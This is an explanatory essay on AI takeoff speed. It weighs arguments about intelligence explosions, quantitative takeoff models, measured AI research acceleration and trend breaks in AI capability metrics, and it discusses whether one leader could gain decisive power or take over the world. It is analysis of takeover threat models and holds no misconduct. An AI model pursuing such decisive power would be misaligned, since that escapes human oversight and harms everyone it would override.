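The mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known reason in 1965. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (recounted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI Impacts noted that this would not strictly be a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but growth could become so fast that it looked like one.

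AI Impacts replied that feedback loops of this kind are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. Grace told Filan that a slow intelligence explosion was arguably already under way, since people had long used software to write better software. AI Impacts said it could change its mind if someone gave a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. As of 2021, Grace had not seen such a model.

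Researchers have since built several. In the first model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of the work, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The calculation uses effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms:

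takeoff in years = tenfold increases in effective compute needed ÷ tenfold increases per year

| Case | Tenfold increases needed | Tenfold increases per year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

Davidson did not build any jump into the model, and the median takeoff is still only about three years.

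In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered what happens once AI does AI research. Better AI adds research effort, which helps improve AI further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. They concluded from the available evidence that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. In this simplified model, the pace of progress depends heavily on r, the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about six years, and the pace keeps rising until progress reaches some physical limit.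 If r is 0.8, ten doublings take about 25 years, and each is slower than the last.

Automating all AI research is therefore not enough alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point and reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour or computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder. In that model, the feedback loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

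*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, as opposed to completing tasks. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks,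 and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

These results provide much of what AI Impacts asked for in 2018. The models show that very fast growth is possible on plausible assumptions, and the loop already seems to be speeding up research at a leading company. Replying that most feedback loops stay small is no longer enough. It is still unclear whether this loop will last. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it does not lead to a fast takeoff. A doubled pace is compatible with either value of r above.

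### Fast progress without a jump

Doubling the pace of AI progress would also fall far short of a jump. On AI Impacts' measure, a trend that speeds up by a factor of s is (s − 1) × t years ahead of its old path after t years. AI would need ten years to get ten years ahead at twice the old pace, about 13 months at ten times the pace, and about five weeks at a hundred times. In each case, it could get there without any single large step.

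Anyone who checked only once a year would see the fastest of these as an enormous jump. Grace acknowledged to Filan that it is "not quite clear what counts as one go". If many small steps happened within ten minutes, AI Impacts might look at progress every ten minutes and count them as one step.

This weakens the fourth premise. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both speed up tenfold and the rival stays six months behind, the leader will be ahead by five years' progress at today's pace. That lead might be enough for decisive power without any jump, though the rival might catch up by copying. Grace conceded in 2018 that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though it seemed less likely.

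The premise is more plausible for a single all-important deployment, since a series of small improvements would normally lead to a series of releases. But a company that kept its best systems for its own research could improve them gradually, then release one that looked like a jump to everyone else.

Grace made a narrower claim for the historical study in the 2021 interview with Filan, applying it mainly to the run-up to an intelligence explosion. A strong explosion would be so unusual that Grace would not rule out very fast progress within it just because other technologies rarely jump. But for an explosion to begin without a build-up, AI's ability to help with AI research would have to go "from meh to suddenly quite good", which would itself be the kind of jump the study looked for.

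The rarity of past jumps is therefore a reason to doubt that takeoff will begin without warning, and recent measurements support that doubt. Agents complete 46% of a set of research tasks, up from 23% seven months earlier, so they are improving fast but still passing through intermediate levels of ability. How fast progress becomes after that depends on quantities like r. Records of jumps in ships and bridges can't show whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, because the first doubling takes a year in both cases and neither involves a jump.

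## Whether past technologies are a good guide to AI

AI Impacts starts by assuming that AI is as likely to see a sudden jump as any other technology. In 2018 it called the reasons for treating AI differently "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Some critics reject this starting point because ships and bridges may have too little in common with AI. Others object to the quantities the study tracked, or to measuring jumps in years of past progress when a field is moving as fast as AI.

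### Ships, bridges and brains

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued with Shah about the comparison in September 2021, in a follow-up to Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano. Bensinger thought the impact of the first AGI would depend on how intelligence works. He argued that estimating that impact would require facts about computer science and human cognition, and that a long list of inventions that didn't take over the world, such as the first telescope and the first steam engine, would hardly help. He agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but didn't think this meant it would be only slightly better than the AI that came before it.

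General intelligence has also let one species, humans, take over the world already. Bensinger didn't think this made a second takeover certain, but he thought people shouldn't dismiss one the way they would dismiss a takeover by a coffee company. He compared relying on the base rate for all technologies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

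Shah replied that a pattern can be good evidence even if nobody knows what causes it. If discoveries in many fields very rarely have a large immediate impact, there is probably some reason, and a forecaster who knows nothing more should expect it to apply to the next field too. Shah gave the example of estimating the chance that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice can safely put it below 10%. The estimate should rise a little if they learn that she loves Halloween, and a lot if they learn that she runs a haunted house every year. For AI, Shah started at about 5% and had found no reason to change that estimate much.

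Bensinger and Shah tested their methods on an imaginary case. In 1800 an alien announces that entirely new physics will let people build a bomb that can destroy a city, and someone has to estimate the chance that the first such bomb will destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought that very uncertain reasoning about physics would still be more useful than the history of boats and buildings, and that a very low estimate would be unjustified. Shah would still start at 5% if one in twenty past technologies had been that extreme. But "entirely new physics" is the kind of detail that should change the estimate, and Shah agreed that knowing it makes reference classes harder to use.

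Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested that history can be informative even if intelligence has nothing in common with bridges. If great leaps of insight are rare, people are more likely to take a route to AGI that doesn't need one. Bensinger answered that this is almost no evidence about how powerful a bomb will be on either route. That is true, but which route people find first matters a good deal, and the record of past inventors is evidence about that.

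Most of the remaining disagreement was over whether human-level AI will involve anything like new physics or will be present AI scaled up. Shah guessed that it would be present AI scaled up, especially if AGI came soon, and saw no reason to think that a human brain was different in kind from an artificial neural network. Bensinger was struck that brains can do particle physics and biochemistry, although neither field existed in the environment where brains evolved. He thought an AI that could generalize like that might be a new kind of system, but allowed that facts he didn't know might show otherwise.

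AI's development since then mostly favours Shah. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that today's varied AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-3 in 2020. Agents built on the same process now complete nearly half of a set of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Somebody could still find a very different route to human-level AI, but it would have to overtake the current one, which has already produced agents that do part of the researchers' work.

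The biggest addition has been large-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. It produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Someone who shares Bensinger's view could call this a small piece of new physics. It moved AI's trends up a step and made them steeper, but the change was far smaller than the more than two-thousandfold jump from the best chemical explosive to the first nuclear bombs. This one modest case doesn't rule out a bigger one later.

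### Which metric to watch

Progress can look smooth to specialists while its effects surprise everyone else. Large ships, for example, may have improved steadily in Europe, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. One commenter on Sempere's study argued that with enough archives and hindsight, people can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic, whose case numbers followed a smooth curve. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change suddenly affected other large groups and how they made decisions.

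Sempere replied that he hadn't explained the jumps away, since he had counted 12 big ones among 50 technologies. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but he included it because it improved so fast that German submarines became much less effective. This is a fair defence of his own sample, but the objection applies more strongly to AI Impacts' method, because it scores each record against the one before and could miss a rapid series of moderate improvements.

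People had a similar argument about GPT-3. Its score on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, was roughly in line with past progress. The writer Gwern Branwen considered this irrelevant, because it was hard to tell what a model with a given score could do in practice. For example, GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, and nobody in the discussion knew of a forecast of when a model would be able to.

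One participant explained how smooth progress could produce such a surprise. An ability like arithmetic tends to rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow, but developers increase the size of their models in big steps. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2, released the year before. A step that large can take a model halfway up the curve. If a dangerous ability developed the same way, it could be absent from one model and well advanced in the next.

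This problem is still unsolved. When Pachocki published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

People who expect gradual progress reply that almost everything jumps on some metric. Every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and plenty of other examples are easy to find in hindsight. One proponent of this view also found it a bit suspicious that the things said to have jumped were hard to measure. But arithmetic is easy to measure, so difficulty of measurement can't explain all the reported jumps.

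Another participant used Go to illustrate a useful forecast. Ratings of Go programs rise fairly smoothly, so a forecaster could extend the trend to the level of human professionals and predict roughly when programs would suddenly start beating them. This works only if someone knows what rating matches that level. The participant expected AI to become capable of serious security analysis of 2020's software before 2050, but was unsure when, and thought the change would look sudden in retrospect.

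Another commenter on Sempere's study pointed out that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. GPT-3, for example, could have jumped in reasoning or writing code without jumping in text prediction, though the commenter thought it probably hadn't. If ten abilities mattered and each independently had a 5% chance of jumping, the chance of at least one jump would be about 40%. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the real figure would be lower, but the base rate for a single trend still understates the chance that some important ability will jump.

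### Ten years is a long time in AI

AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of past progress, which is an enormous amount in AI. In 2020, the commenter who had called GPT-3 a textbook case of continuous progress gave the example of a secret US AI project that is completed after five years at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the biggest known projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest training runs had recently been growing slightly more than tenfold a year, so spending ten thousand times as much would put the project a little under four years ahead, too little to count even as a moderate jump.

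The commenter used this to argue that a jump in AI spending was unlikely, and that a jump caused by spending is easier to foresee than one caused by a technical surprise. It also suggests that the yardstick is too demanding. At tenfold growth a year, a ten-year jump takes ten billion times the resources. Starting from $100 million, that is roughly ten thousand times what the world produces in a year. A hundred-year jump would take 10^100 times the resources. Nobody could produce a jump of either size by spending more, so the lack of one is no evidence that AI spending won't jump unexpectedly.

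METR's time horizon gives a similar result. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a ten-year jump would mean going directly from a model that could handle one-hour tasks to one that could handle tasks of about 145,000 hours, more than seventy years of full-time work. The George Washington Bridge was less than twice as long as the previous record holder, but it was 54 years ahead of even an exponential trend. An AI model that doubled the time horizon in a single step would be seven months ahead.

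Measuring jumps in years still makes sense if the concern is how much preparation time people lose, but then the threshold should depend on how much time they need. A four-year jump to human-level AI would be too small to count in AI Impacts' results, yet it could eliminate all the preparation time that governments and companies had expected.

### Breaks in AI's own trends

The history of AI is a closer comparison than ships and bridges, but it is much shorter. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Progress was regular apart from a four-year jump in 2008. AI Impacts also found that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump in image recognition, whether it measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

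The chess result is stronger evidence than the AlexNet result, because the trend before AlexNet covered only two years. An error rate also can't fall below zero, which limits how many years ahead of a straight-line trend even a perfect system could be.

A clearer break came with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for it in four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale of general capability
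- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch AI, a research organization, fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data, mainly over the following six months. For the first three metrics, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no break, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first three metrics mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

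*METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about three and a half for models released since 2024. At that rate, the trend would still not be ten years ahead of its old path until 2034. But the combination of a one-off jump and a faster trend matches what AI Impacts had seen in superconductors and several other technologies. It is also mild evidence against Christiano's 2021 prediction that machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew.

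There may have been fewer breaks in the trend of AI progress than there seem to be. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have got the same boost from reasoning models that OpenAI got about a year earlier. The pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, but it did not double twice at the leading edge of the field.

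The choice of scale can also create an apparent break. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a constant pace would appear to move quickly through the first range and then slow down.

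The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training and before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

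As an illustration, AI Impacts' yardstick can be applied to this change in pace. Ten months at the new pace lowers the loss by 0.13, which would have taken 5.9 years at the old pace. Progress is therefore about five years ahead of the old trend, half the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. OpenAI also made this gain over several models, so no single model produced all of it. If the new pace continued, progress would be ten years ahead of the old trend in about October 2027.

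The five-year figure could easily be too high. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The old pace was also unusually slow, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power within a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely true. If it is right, much of the break was OpenAI catching up after a stall, which AI Impacts' formula doesn't count as a jump.

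According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that the loss of OpenAI's models had departed from its trend, while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, had not. METR tentatively suggests that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output.

Loss also misses a large part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

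From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply while the ECI stayed on its existing trend. A forecaster would have needed to track both measures to see the full progress of the first period and the sharp drop in loss in the second.
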